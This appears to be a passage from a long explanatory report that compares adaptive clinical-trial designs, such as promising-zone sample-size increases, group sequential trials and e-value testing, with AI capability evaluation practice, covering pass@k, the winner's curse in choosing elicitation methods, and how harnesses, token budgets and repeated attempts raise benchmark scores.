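The gambler's capital at any moment is the e-value. With α at 2.5%, the trial succeeds if the e-value ever reaches 40, which is 1/α. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability of this is at most 1 in 40, however long the betting continues. This is because no strategy for stopping can make fair bets profitable on average. If the gambler had more than a 1-in-40 chance of ever reaching £40, she could stop as soon as she got there and would have, on average, more than the £1 she started with.

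The guarantee covers every possible stopping point, so it holds even when the reason for stopping is a bad one. A sponsor could extend a trial because the result was just short of significance, run out of money, find more and extend it again. The false-positive rate would still be at most 2.5%, as long as the gambler always fixed her bet before seeing the next result.

This freedom reduces power. Suppose the gambler in the schizophrenia trial chooses her bets to make her capital grow as fast as possible if the drug's true advantage is 2 points. With a limit of 442 patients, she has about a 67% chance of reaching £40, compared with the 80% power of a single ordinary test. She would need a limit of about 590 patients to reach 80%. A trial that reaches £40 early can stop early, which partly offsets the larger limit.

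She also has to guess the size of the effect. If the true advantage is 1 point and she bets as if it were 2, her capital does not tend to grow. Statisticians usually handle this by splitting the initial stake among bets designed for different effect sizes, which reduces power somewhat further.

An evaluator can apply the same reasoning to a language model's success rate by running a separate set of bets against every possible rate and keeping those against which the gambler's capital has never reached 20. These rates form a 95% interval that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops testing. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the 2026 paper discussed earlier, applies intervals with this property to model testing.

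They would also give Epstein's rule for the clinical benchmark the error control it lacks when an evaluator adds questions and checks again. But the guarantee applies only to the success rate of one fixed combination of model, prompts and tools, so it doesn't hold when an evaluator tries several elicitation methods and reports the best score.

### What regulators accept

The FDA's 2019 guidance accepts tests that combine the stages of a trial in a preplanned way, as well as tests that preserve the conditional error. The weighted test and Müller and Schäfer's method both qualify. The FDA's E20 draft generally recommends methods that stay valid even if the committee departs from the rule for changing the sample size, such as preset weights. According to the draft, conventional tests are not appropriate for most trials that change sample size because of an interim effect.

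The word "most" allows the ordinary test in a promising-zone trial, since the mathematics behind it is sound, but a sponsor who chose it would be going against the draft's general advice. The 2019 guidance covers a similar case, in which a trial has a more lenient final test in return for a binding promise to stop if the interim results are poor. If such a trial continues anyway, the FDA will probably consider that it has failed to provide evidence of effectiveness, whatever the final result.

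Both documents expect sponsors to write down the rule for changing the trial's size, even if the test would be valid without one. Regulators need the rule to calculate the trial's power and expected size. Müller and Schäfer's principle could in theory control the false-positive rate in a trial whose sponsor thought of the change halfway through, but the draft excludes unplanned changes from its scope.

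Ordinary tests are easier to justify if the committee changes the trial's size without looking at which group is ahead. The draft accepts them in some such trials, such as a reasonably large two-group trial that aims to show a drug is better on a continuous measure like a symptom score. In a trial that aims to show a drug is not much worse than an existing one, even this blinded approach can raise the false-positive rate.

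For designs too complicated for a formula, sponsors simulate thousands of trials of a useless drug and count how many succeed. But a drug can be useless in many different circumstances. The FDA gives the example of a cancer trial in which the death rate is the same in both groups. That rate could be 5%, 50% or 99%, and the false-positive rate might differ between these cases. A sponsor has to use medical knowledge and mathematics to decide which cases to simulate.

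The recommendations described here are from the 2025 draft of ICH E20 and may have changed. It is unconfirmed whether the ICH had finalised E20 by December 2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* names an annex on good clinical practice as the final guideline adopted at the June 2026 meeting. RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that the ICH announced on 19 November, after the next scheduled meeting, that it had adopted a guideline on the stability of medicines in storage.

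### Why the estimated effect can still be wrong

A test can hold false positives to 2.5% and still produce a misleading estimate of how well the drug works. Doctors and regulators need that estimate to weigh the drug's benefits against its side effects. Under the FDA's E20 draft, the main estimate should generally have little or no bias (a systematic tendency to be too high or too low).

The bias is easiest to see in trials that stop early for success. They tend to stop when the results are unusually good, so their estimates are too high on average. Enlarging a trial causes bias in a different way, because the interim result affects how much the first patients count in the final average. Suppose the drug's true advantage is 2 points. If the first patients show 1.5 by bad luck, the committee adds patients, and the low result counts for less in the final average. If they show 2.5 by good luck,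 the trial stays at 442 patients and the high result keeps its full weight.

This effect is small in the schizophrenia trial. If the true advantage is 2 points, the ordinary estimate is about 0.02 points too high on average. If the drug is useless, the estimate is about 0.02 points too low on average, because only a lucky start leads to extra patients, whose results dilute that luck. Other rules could produce larger biases, so under the draft, sponsors should calculate or simulate the bias when they plan the trial. They should also examine how much the estimate varies, since a correction that removes bias can make an estimate less precise.

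The average error is small, but errors in particular trials can be larger. Suppose the first 208 patients show an advantage of 1.5 points. The expected final estimate for 682 patients is about 1.85 if the true advantage is 2 points, and about 1.15 if it is 1 point. Someone who looked only at trials that had reached 682 patients would not know whether to adjust their estimates up or down.

Ordinary confidence intervals may also contain the true effect less often than the stated 95%. Investigators who use the weighted test can calculate a matching interval, which contains every effect the test would not reject. Suppose the first 208 patients show a difference of 1.5 points and the next 474 show 1.0. The ordinary estimate is 1.15 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 2.28. The weighted estimate is 1.19, with an interval from 0.05 to 2.33. The weighted method's intervals contain the true effect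 exactly 95% of the time, and its estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The weighted interval is slightly wider than the ordinary one because of the unequal weights.

Bias can also affect outcomes that were not used in the decision to add patients. If patients whose symptoms improve also tend to sleep better, a lucky interim result on the symptom scale will usually come with a lucky result for sleep. The FDA notes that statisticians have studied bias in adaptive trials less thoroughly than false positives, and that some designs may have no established correction. In those cases, it advises sponsors to assess how large the bias could be and to report their estimates of the treatment effect with suitable warnings.

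## Is the design better than planning a larger trial from the start?

A promising-zone trial can keep its false-positive rate at 2.5% and still use patients inefficiently. The sponsor could instead enroll a few more people from the start, or plan a larger trial with the option of stopping early. Statisticians have argued since the early 2000s about which approach is most likely to detect a useful drug for a given number of patients, and much of the argument has been about the schizophrenia trial.

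### What the extra patients buy

The 442-patient plan had 80% power to detect a true advantage of 2 points for the drug. An advantage of 1.6 points would still have mattered to patients, but the trial had only a 61% chance of detecting it. A fixed trial would need 690 patients to raise that chance to 80%. Mehta and Pocock used the promising-zone design to partly close this gap in power without committing the sponsor to a trial of that size. The results below assume a true advantage of 1.6 points.

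| Zone | Chance of landing in it | Power with 442 patients | Power under the rule | Average size under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable | 36% | 30% | 30% | 442 |
| Promising | 23% | 62% | 82% | About 690 |
| Favorable | 41% | 87% | 87% | 442 |
| All trials | 100% | 61% | 65% | 499 |

When interim results fall in the promising zone, the trial's power rises by 20 percentage points. This happens only 23% of the time, so overall power rises by only 4 or 5 points, to 66% according to Jennison. The average sample size rises by 57 patients, or 13%.

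If 100 sponsors each test a drug with a true advantage of 1.6 points in 442 patients, about 61 trials succeed and 39 fail. About 25 of the failures come from the unfavorable zone and 5 from the favorable zone, and the rule adds no patients in either. It can help only the remaining 9 or so. It turns about 5 of those into successes and adds 5,700 patients across the 100 trials.

### Two simpler trials with the same power

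Jennison and Turnbull looked for simpler trials that would perform as well as the promising-zone design. The first, a trial with a fixed size of 490 patients, has almost exactly the same power whatever the drug's true effect.

The second was a group sequential trial, which can stop early based on the results of the first 208 patients. It stops for success if the interim z-score is at least 2.54, a difference of about 2.6 points, and for futility if the z-score is 0.12 or lower, meaning the drug is barely ahead at best. Otherwise it continues to 514 patients and needs a final z-score of at least 2.00 to succeed. That is 5% more patients than in the fixed trial, because a trial that can stop early needs a slightly higher maximum to reach the same power.

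All three designs have practically the same power, so the fairest comparison is the average number of patients they enrol.

| True advantage (points) | Promising-zone trial | Fixed trial | Group sequential trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 465 | 490 | 460 |
| 1.0 | 495 | 490 | 489 |
| 1.6 | 499 | 490 | 491 |
| 2.0 | 491 | 490 | 484 |

The group sequential trial uses fewer patients than the promising-zone trial in every row. The fixed trial uses fewer than the promising-zone trial if the drug has a moderate effect and more if the drug is useless, but these differences are small. At 1.6 points, the fixed trial saves 9 patients out of 499, or less than 2%. It also needs no interim analysis and no secrecy about its size, so in that case the promising-zone trial adds complications without saving any patients.

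The group sequential trial would look much better if its results came in faster. Each patient's outcome takes 26 weeks to measure, and by the time the first 208 outcomes are known, another 208 patients have joined, so stopping at the interim analysis still means enrolling 416 people. If outcomes were available immediately, the trial would average about 442 patients at a true advantage of 1.6 points, the same average size as the original plan, with 66% power instead of 61%.

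The delay also means that the promising-zone trial has already enrolled 416 of its planned 442 patients by the interim analysis, so it is harder to describe as a small trial that grows only when needed. The committee has to decide quickly, or the hospitals will stop enrolling and have to start again.

### Before or after the interim result?

The two sides disagree partly because they judge the design at different moments. Jennison and Turnbull judge it before the trial starts, when nobody knows which zone the interim result will fall in, so they weight the increase from 62% to 82% by how often it would happen. They prefer whichever design needs fewer patients on average, provided the designs have the same power at every possible effect size.

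A sponsor who chooses the promising-zone design also chooses what happens in the other two zones. The sponsor can easily make the gain within the promising zone look larger by narrowing the zone or raising the cap, even if the trial as a whole becomes less efficient. Edwards, Walters and colleagues, in *A systematic review of the “promising zone” design* (2020), report a similar argument from the statisticians Freidlin and Korn that a gain in conditional power is of no real use unless overall power also rises.

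Supporters of the design judge it from the interim analysis, when the sponsor has already paid for the first patients and knows which zone the result falls in. The sponsor then has to decide only whether to pay for another 240 patients, and raising the chance of success from 62% to 82% may well justify the cost. This is a reasonable way to decide at that point, but it doesn't show that the sponsor was right to plan for 442 patients at the start.

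### Spreading the extra patients more widely

Jennison and Turnbull also found that smaller increases in sample size over a wider range of interim results make better use of the extra patients, because the first extra patients in a trial add more power than later ones.

Suppose the true advantage is 1.6 points and the interim difference is 1.25. The promising-zone rule doubles the trial to 884 patients. The first 100 extra patients raise the chance of success by about 12 percentage points, but the last 100 raise it by less than 5. If the interim difference is 1 point, the rule adds no patients, although 100 more would raise the chance of success by almost 13 points. A sponsor could therefore gain power by adding fewer patients in the first case and some in the second.

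Jennison and Turnbull's rule does this by setting a price on each patient. For every possible interim result, the committee chooses the total size N* that maximises

conditional power − γ(N* − 442)

Here γ is the smallest gain in conditional power that justifies adding one more patient. The rule calculates conditional power assuming a true advantage of 1.6 points, whatever the interim estimate. It also uses the weighted test, so the committee can add patients at any interim result.

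If γ is 0.0011, each extra patient has to add about 0.11 percentage points of conditional power. The two rules then give the following sample sizes.

| Interim difference (points) | Gain from the first 100 extra patients (percentage points) | Size under the promising-zone rule | Size under the priced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11.4 | 442 | About 560 |
| 1.00 | 12.6 | 442 | About 560 |
| 1.25 | 12.3 | 884 | About 530 |
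| 1.50 | 11.4 | 682 | About 500 |
| 1.75 | 10.0 | 488 | About 470 |
| 2.00 | 8.4 | 442 | 442 |

The rule that weighs extra patients against extra power enrolls up to about 140 more patients whenever the interim difference is between about 0.4 and 1.9 points. The trial keeps the same overall power of 66% with an average of about 483 patients instead of 499. Jennison and Turnbull proved that, if the true advantage is 1.6 points, no rule with the same power and the same limits on size can have a smaller average. Their own version lowers the average a little more by letting enrollment stop at 416, the number of patients already enrolled at the interim analysis.

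Many sponsors would find the first row of the table hard to accept. The interim difference of 0.5 points is less than a third of the 1.6-point advantage the rule assumes. If that assumption is right, the original trial still has a 27% chance of success and adding patients is worthwhile, but if the interim estimate is right, the chance is only 4%. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 1.6-point advantage, but a sponsor who sees such a weak result has less reason to expect it than before the trial.

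### Does the criticism apply to adaptive designs in general?

The schizophrenia trial is one example of a general result. In *On the inefficiency of the adaptive design for monitoring clinical trials* (2003), Tsiatis and Mehta proved that for any design that changes its sample size in response to the interim effect, some group sequential test does better. At any given point, a trial using that test is more likely to have already stopped for success if the drug works, or for lack of effect if it doesn't. Mehta later wrote the guide to promising-zone trials.

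The better test in the proof may need an analysis at every size at which the adaptive trial could have ended. The schizophrenia trial could have ended at any total from 442 to 884, and no committee would meet hundreds of times to review the data. A sponsor limited to two analyses could therefore still gain something by changing the trial's size.

In 2006, Jennison and Turnbull compared the best possible designs of each kind to measure how much a sponsor could gain. Ordinary group sequential trials provided almost all the available savings, while some published adaptive designs were quite inefficient. *Adaptive trial designs*, a review of late-stage trials, reaches a similar conclusion about designs that set their sample size by conditional power and use a weighted test.

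A group sequential trial needs only a few analyses to reduce the number of patients used. Jennison gives figures for trials with 90% power, averaged over two cases, one where the drug has no effect and one where it works as well as planned. With two equally spaced analyses, the best trial uses 73% as many patients as a fixed trial. That falls to 59% with five analyses and 52% with twenty. However, the sponsor has to be prepared to enroll more patients than a fixed trial would, up to 13% more with two analyses and 38% more with five.

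In their 2011 comments on Mehta and Pocock's guide, Emerson, Levin and Emerson objected more specifically to calculating conditional power from the interim estimate, because this counts the same chance error twice. The statistician Ekkehard Glimm made the same objection. In 2013, Emerson, Levin and Emerson found that the design becomes more efficient when the interim analysis comes later.

### Who can pay for the larger trial?

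Mehta and Pocock did not dispute the calculations. They described Jennison and Turnbull's earlier results as "of great theoretical interest but of limited practical value" to companies running trials. They replied that many sponsors cannot raise the money for a large trial before seeing any results.

In their second example, a trial of a drug for patients with acute coronary disease, the sponsor expected 8.7% of patients on placebo to have a serious complication within 48 hours. If the drug reduced that rate by 20%, a trial of 8,000 patients would have about an 83% chance of detecting the effect. A 15% reduction would also be valuable, but the same trial would have only about a 57% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take 13,853 patients.

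Jennison estimates that late-stage trials can cost between €10,000 and €50,000 per patient. At €10,000 per patient, the larger of the two coronary trials would cost almost €59 million more than the smaller one. Few small companies could raise that much extra when the drug might work well enough for the smaller trial to suffice. Requiring maximum elicitation effort in every AI evaluation would raise the same question of whether to commit resources in advance or only when needed.

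But comparing 8,000 patients with 13,853 makes the promising-zone design look better than it is, because the design does not raise power to 80% either. Suppose the committee looks at the first 5,600 patients, can at most double the trial and aims for a conditional power of 80%. If the drug reduces complications by 15%, the overall power rises from 57% to about 62%. A fixed trial of about 9,000 patients would have the same power, so the sponsor is choosing between committing to 8,000 patients and committing to about 9,000.

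In this case the promising-zone trial is slightly more efficient than the fixed one, with an average of about 8,900 patients. Its interim analysis comes after 70% of the planned patients, compared with 47% in the schizophrenia trial. The case against the design therefore depends partly on when the interim analysis takes place. A group sequential trial would be a stronger alternative here, because outcomes are measured at 48 hours and the trial could stop without hundreds of patients still waiting for results.

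The funding argument is weak for the schizophrenia trial. The fixed alternative needs 48 more patients at the start, which would cost €0.5 million to €2.4 million. A sponsor who cannot afford that is unlikely to have the money for 442 extra patients if the interim result is near the bottom of the promising zone. Jennison points out that both kinds of trial require the sponsor to be able to reach the maximum size. If the money for the extra patients may not arrive, the promising-zone trial has less power than calculated.

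Turnbull describes how companies could misuse the design. A company that cannot afford a proper trial might assume an unrealistically large effect, run a small trial, and then present the predictably disappointing early results as promising enough to deserve more investment. If those results are slightly worse, the trial falls in the unfavorable zone, and patients have taken part in a study that was too small from the start.

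### A compromise between the two sides

The two sides have since moved closer together. Jennison and Turnbull wrote that the framework is valuable for designing trials if sponsors avoid the problems the two had identified. In *Optimal promising zone designs* (2019), Hsiao, Liu and Mehta accepted Jennison and Turnbull's method as the standard for measuring efficiency. All three worked at Cytel, a company that sells software and advice for designing trials. Their new design uses a weighted test and calculates conditional power by assuming that the drug has the smallest effect that would matter to patients, instead of using the interim estimate.

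One example is a trial in advanced pancreatic cancer that compared how long patients lived without their disease getting worse. It measured the hazard ratio, which is the rate of progression or death on the drug divided by the rate in the control group. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that the rate is 25% lower on the drug. The planned trial would end after 280 patients had progressed or died. It had 92% power if the hazard ratio was 0.67, but only 67% if it was 0.75. To have 90% power at 0.75, the trial would have to continue until 500 patients had progressed or died.

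The committee looks at the results after 140 events. It can extend the trial to as many as 420 events, but only if doing so brings conditional power to at least 80%, assuming a true hazard ratio of 0.75. It adds no more events than it needs to reach 90%. Under these rules, it extends the trial if the interim hazard ratio is between about 0.67 and 0.82.

Jennison and Turnbull's rule gives this trial 2 to 3 percentage points more overall power for the same average size. But it starts extending the trial at a hazard ratio of about 0.99, when patients on the drug are doing almost no better than those on placebo. At that point, adding 140 events, a 50% increase, raises conditional power only from 16% to 39%. Hsiao and colleagues say most sponsors would not consider this an acceptable return. At the bottom of Hsiao and colleagues' zone, the same increase raises conditional power from 55% to 80%.

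With the 80% minimum added to Jennison and Turnbull's rule, the two designs performed almost identically. The promising-zone design is therefore about as efficient as possible for a sponsor who insists on that minimum, and the minimum accounts for the loss of 2 to 3 points. Lowering the minimum to 60% would raise overall power from 74% to 78%, but the committee would extend more trials, adding about 24 events on average.

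Hsiao and colleagues also tested the original 2011 design. With an average of 499 patients and a true advantage of 1.6 points, the schizophrenia trial had 65% power under the old rule and 67% under a new one. Mehta, who helped write both papers, considered the loss of about 2 percentage points small enough that using the interim estimate was still reasonable when a sponsor cannot say what the smallest worthwhile effect is.

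The remaining disagreement is about what sponsors should want. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that a large company with many trials can aim to maximise overall power, since its gains and losses will average out. A small company with one drug may care more about its chance of success after a promising result. But patients and regulators are affected by the combined results of all companies, including those whose trials were too small and got no extra patients. The case for judging designs by overall power is stronger from their point of view.

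### What has happened in real trials

Edwards and colleagues searched for trials that had used the design up to August 2020 and found 30, of which 15 were complete. For 13 of the completed trials, they could establish what happened at the interim analysis:

- 7 trials enrolled more patients.
- 4 continued at their original size.
- 2 stopped early, one because the drug had clearly succeeded and one because it was unlikely to.

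In most of these trials, the design was more modest than in the schizophrenia example. The interim analysis took place at a median of 60% of planned enrolment. The median cap on the sample size increase was 50%, and the median actual increase was 12%. The lower limit of the promising zone ranged from a conditional power of 30% to 71%.

Seven of the 13 trials were enlarged, more than the schizophrenia calculation would suggest, since that trial would land in its promising zone less than a quarter of the time. Some of the real zones were wider, with upper limits of 90% or 95%. The reviewers also warn that trials stopped early for poor results may have gone unpublished. They had trouble identifying trials that used the design, and excluded 19 records because the reports did not explain how the investigators had changed the sample size.

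The review does not report how many of the enlarged trials succeeded. Even if it did, readers could not conclude from a success that the extra patients were necessary, or from a failure that they were wasted. Arguments for or against the design still depend mainly on calculations and simulations.

In *Unblinded Sample Size Re-estimation in Randomised Controlled Trials*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Edwards (2020) reanalysed existing data to show what interim results would have been at different times. The 21 case studies included trials of treatments for depression and epilepsy. From 57% of the way through, the estimated effect was within one standard error of the final one. This agreement is less reassuring because the final result includes the early patients, which tends to bring the two estimates together.

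Edwards recommends doing the interim analysis after 60% to 70% of the planned patients and capping any increase at 50% to 100% of the original sample size. For calculating conditional power, the thesis suggests assuming a treatment effect somewhat more optimistic than the interim estimate. The interim estimate worked best when the drug was disappointing, and the planned effect worked best when the plan was about right. The suggested value did reasonably well in both cases.

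Two large trials of this kind ended very differently. CHAMPION PHOENIX compared the blood thinner cangrelor with an existing drug, clopidogrel, in patients having a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Its design allowed the trial to stop early or to enrol more patients than planned. *Consistent Reduction in Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction With Cangrelor* reports that the trial randomised 11,145 patients. Those on cangrelor had fewer complications from reduced blood flow within 48 hours, and *Variation in Patient Profiles and Outcomes in US and Non-US Subgroups* describes the trial as the basis for the drug's approval. It is unconfirmed which zone the interim result fell in or whether the committee changed the trial's size, so the trial's success cannot be credited to the adaptive rule.

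VALOR tested the drug vosaroxin in adults with acute myeloid leukaemia that had returned or not responded to treatment. All the patients received standard chemotherapy, and half also received vosaroxin. The trial grew after its interim analysis and eventually randomised 711 patients. The number of patients added and the conditional power at the interim analysis are unconfirmed. *Emerging therapies for acute myeloid leukemia* reports median survival of 7.5 months with vosaroxin and 6.1 months without it. The p-value was 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so the enlarged trial missed its main goal.

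Other results were more favorable. Complete remission was almost twice as common with vosaroxin (30% compared with 16%). A planned analysis that stopped counting survival time once patients received a stem cell transplant also found a survival benefit. But *The blind men and the AML elephant* questioned how much the drug had advanced treatment, partly because about 80% of patients stopped after the first of four intended cycles because of treatment failure, toxicity or death. A larger sample had made the estimate of survival more precise, but doctors still had to decide whether a 6-week difference that narrowly missed significance justified using the drug.

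## Does more elicitation effort behave like more patients?

The extra patients in VALOR made the estimate of vosaroxin's effect more precise but could not make the drug work better. Repeat runs of an AI evaluation also only make the estimate more precise, but added elicitation can raise the score itself.

### Repeat runs

If the invented laboratory's model still scores 45% after 300 more hacking tasks, the margin of error is just under 5 points, so the whole interval lies below the pass mark of 50%. The model, prompts and tools have stayed the same, so the methods that protect a trial from false positives when it adds patients work here too.

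Running the same 100 tasks again reduces the margin of error much less than adding new tasks. Suppose the model solves half of all such tasks 90% of the time and never solves the other half, for an average score of 45%. Running each task ten times would cut the margin only from 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. Running a thousand different tasks once each would cut it to 3 points. Repeating the same tasks is like measuring each patient's symptoms ten times instead of enrolling new patients.

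Even a very precise score applies only to the elicitation method that produced it, so the laboratory cannot tell from its 400 tasks how the model would do with better tools.

### Success over many attempts

The simplest kind of added elicitation is to let the model try again. If it solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

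1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. Evaluators call the result pass@k.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A model that solves a task 5% of the time is far below a 50% pass mark if it gets one attempt, but above it if it gets 14 and needs to succeed only once. A 50% threshold therefore means little without a stated number of attempts.

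The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can run the model hundreds of times and test each answer, but someone breaking into a company's live network may get caught on the first failure. The formula also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy for a working exploit but hard for a piece of advice.

The average score across a set of tasks does not determine how many of them a model would solve with repeated attempts. If the laboratory's model has a 45% chance of solving each task, ten attempts would solve almost all of them. If it solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the rest never, its average is also 45%, but ten attempts would solve only about 50%. Running a thousand new tasks once each would not distinguish these cases, but running every task twice would, because the model would succeed both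 times on about 20% of tasks in the first case and 40% in the second.

Evaluators who have run each task n times usually estimate pass@k with a formula that Mark Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for testing code-writing models. For a task with c successes, it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain a success. If a model solved a task in 2 of 10 runs, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain no success, so the estimate for five attempts is 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula would give 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

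### Choosing the best of several methods

An evaluator who tries many elicitation methods has to decide which score to report. The highest score is partly luck, though reporting it seems natural because the aim is to find out what the model can do.

Suppose the laboratory tries ten methods, each with a true success rate of 40%, on the same 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The largest of ten independent chance errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the best method is expected to score 40 + 1.54 × 4.9, or about 47.5%. There is a 24% chance that at least one method scores 50% or more, which would be a false alarm. With 50 such methods, the expected best score rises to about 51%.

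Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is somewhat weaker if the methods tend to fail on the same tasks. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the best of ten would score about 45% on average.

Evaluators can avoid it by choosing a method on one set of tasks, the development tasks, then scoring only the winner on held-out tasks, which played no part in the choice. The winner's luck does not carry over, so in this example its held-out score would average 40%. METR's 2024 procedure separated its tasks this way.

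Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how large the problem can be. They had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a small set of questions, and they also scored every version on 600 held-out questions. When the small set had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

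A statistical correction can partly substitute for fresh questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, reports that such a correction reduces the inflation but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank.

When hard tasks are scarce, holding some out makes both the final score and the choice of method less reliable. If the laboratory has only 100 tasks and splits them in half, the margin around its final score widens from 10 points to 14. With only 50 tasks for choosing between a method with a true success rate of 40% and one with 50%, it would pick the worse one about 16% of the time. The held-out score would then be a fair estimate of the worse method's success rate but would understate what the model can do. Held-out tasks therefore protect against false alarms caused by luck, but the laboratory can still miss a threshold crossing if its elicitation is weak.

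Held-out tasks can also become development tasks through reuse. This happens when an evaluator sees a held-out score of 45%, tries more methods and scores the new best one on the same tasks. Each round of added elicitation therefore needs new held-out tasks or a correction for reusing the old ones. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) follows a stricter practice. It bases its design on development evidence, seals the test set and documents the changes made afterwards.

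### How much extra effort has raised scores

One of the largest recorded gains came from changing only the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives one model's scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the model's working memory.

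| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The best score was 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness. Picking the best of six settings explains very little of that gap, because every Provider Adapter score is above 96%. Spending does not explain it either, since the Provider Adapter harness was cheaper at every setting. A rule that measured elicitation effort in dollars would have ranked these tests in the wrong order. Under the Standard harness, the model also scored lower with low reasoning than with none.

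ARC Prize plans to report both figures because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with features its own developer built for it. A safety evaluator would usually care more about the Provider Adapter figure if attackers can use those features too.

Sometimes a better harness mainly makes a model faster. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models do by typing commands into a computer. With the default time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex than with a simpler harness called Terminus-2. Most of the gap closed when the tasks had more time, so an evaluator could have found most of the missing ability by extending the limit.

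#### Larger token budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests, run with the security company Irregular, in which models could spend up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a set of private hacking tasks. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

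AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The example is illustrative, but its gain of a little over 5 percentage points per doubling of tokens fits the pattern. The extra tokens were not very expensive. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost around $5,000.

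Results in other subjects are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind some of AISI's findings, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five public benchmarks. They ran each task ten times per model with the same simple harness, and in half of those runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain when they increased the budget from the usual published level to the largest they tested.

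| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversation) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

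The total gain on Terminal-Bench was small, but the budget grew by only a third, and the gain per doubling of the budget was almost as large as on FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

Extra effort on HealthBench helps when it goes into more attempts rather than longer ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best, the share of conversations that met their standard for success rose from 50% to 78%. The same change raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but it added less than 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath.

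These gains depend on someone recognising the best answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when it was told which answers were wrong, and by 9 when it was not. Even the 9-point gain is an overestimate, because the researchers credited a run if any of its answers was correct. A patient who received ten pieces of medical advice would have no grader to identify the correct one.

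#### More money and more attempts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to write a proof that a computer could check. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each of five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 problems and the others solved none.

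Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the software around it. It reports that the model solved 5 of the 68 in all. The total cost was over $220,000, about eleven times that of the benchmark run. Epoch does not count the extra attempts towards the model's score. Because so much varied between them, we cannot tell whether the larger budgets, the repeated attempts or the software changes improved the result.

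Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, break down the attempts:

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Across these 61 problems, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had a 7% chance of success, we would expect the model to have solved about 13 different problems. It solved 5, because most of its successes were on the same two. The formula for repeated attempts gives far too high a figure when an evaluator applies an average success rate to tasks of very different difficulty.

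The budget limit also changed the official score. The software counted GPT-6 Astra's usage at about half its real price, so failed attempts actually cost around $550. The model solved problem 1 in that run for $405, but Epoch disallowed the solution because it exceeded the $300 limit. With a limit of $405, the score would have been 3 of 68.

Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes work by other groups, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure what further elicitation of GPT-6 Astra would have achieved.

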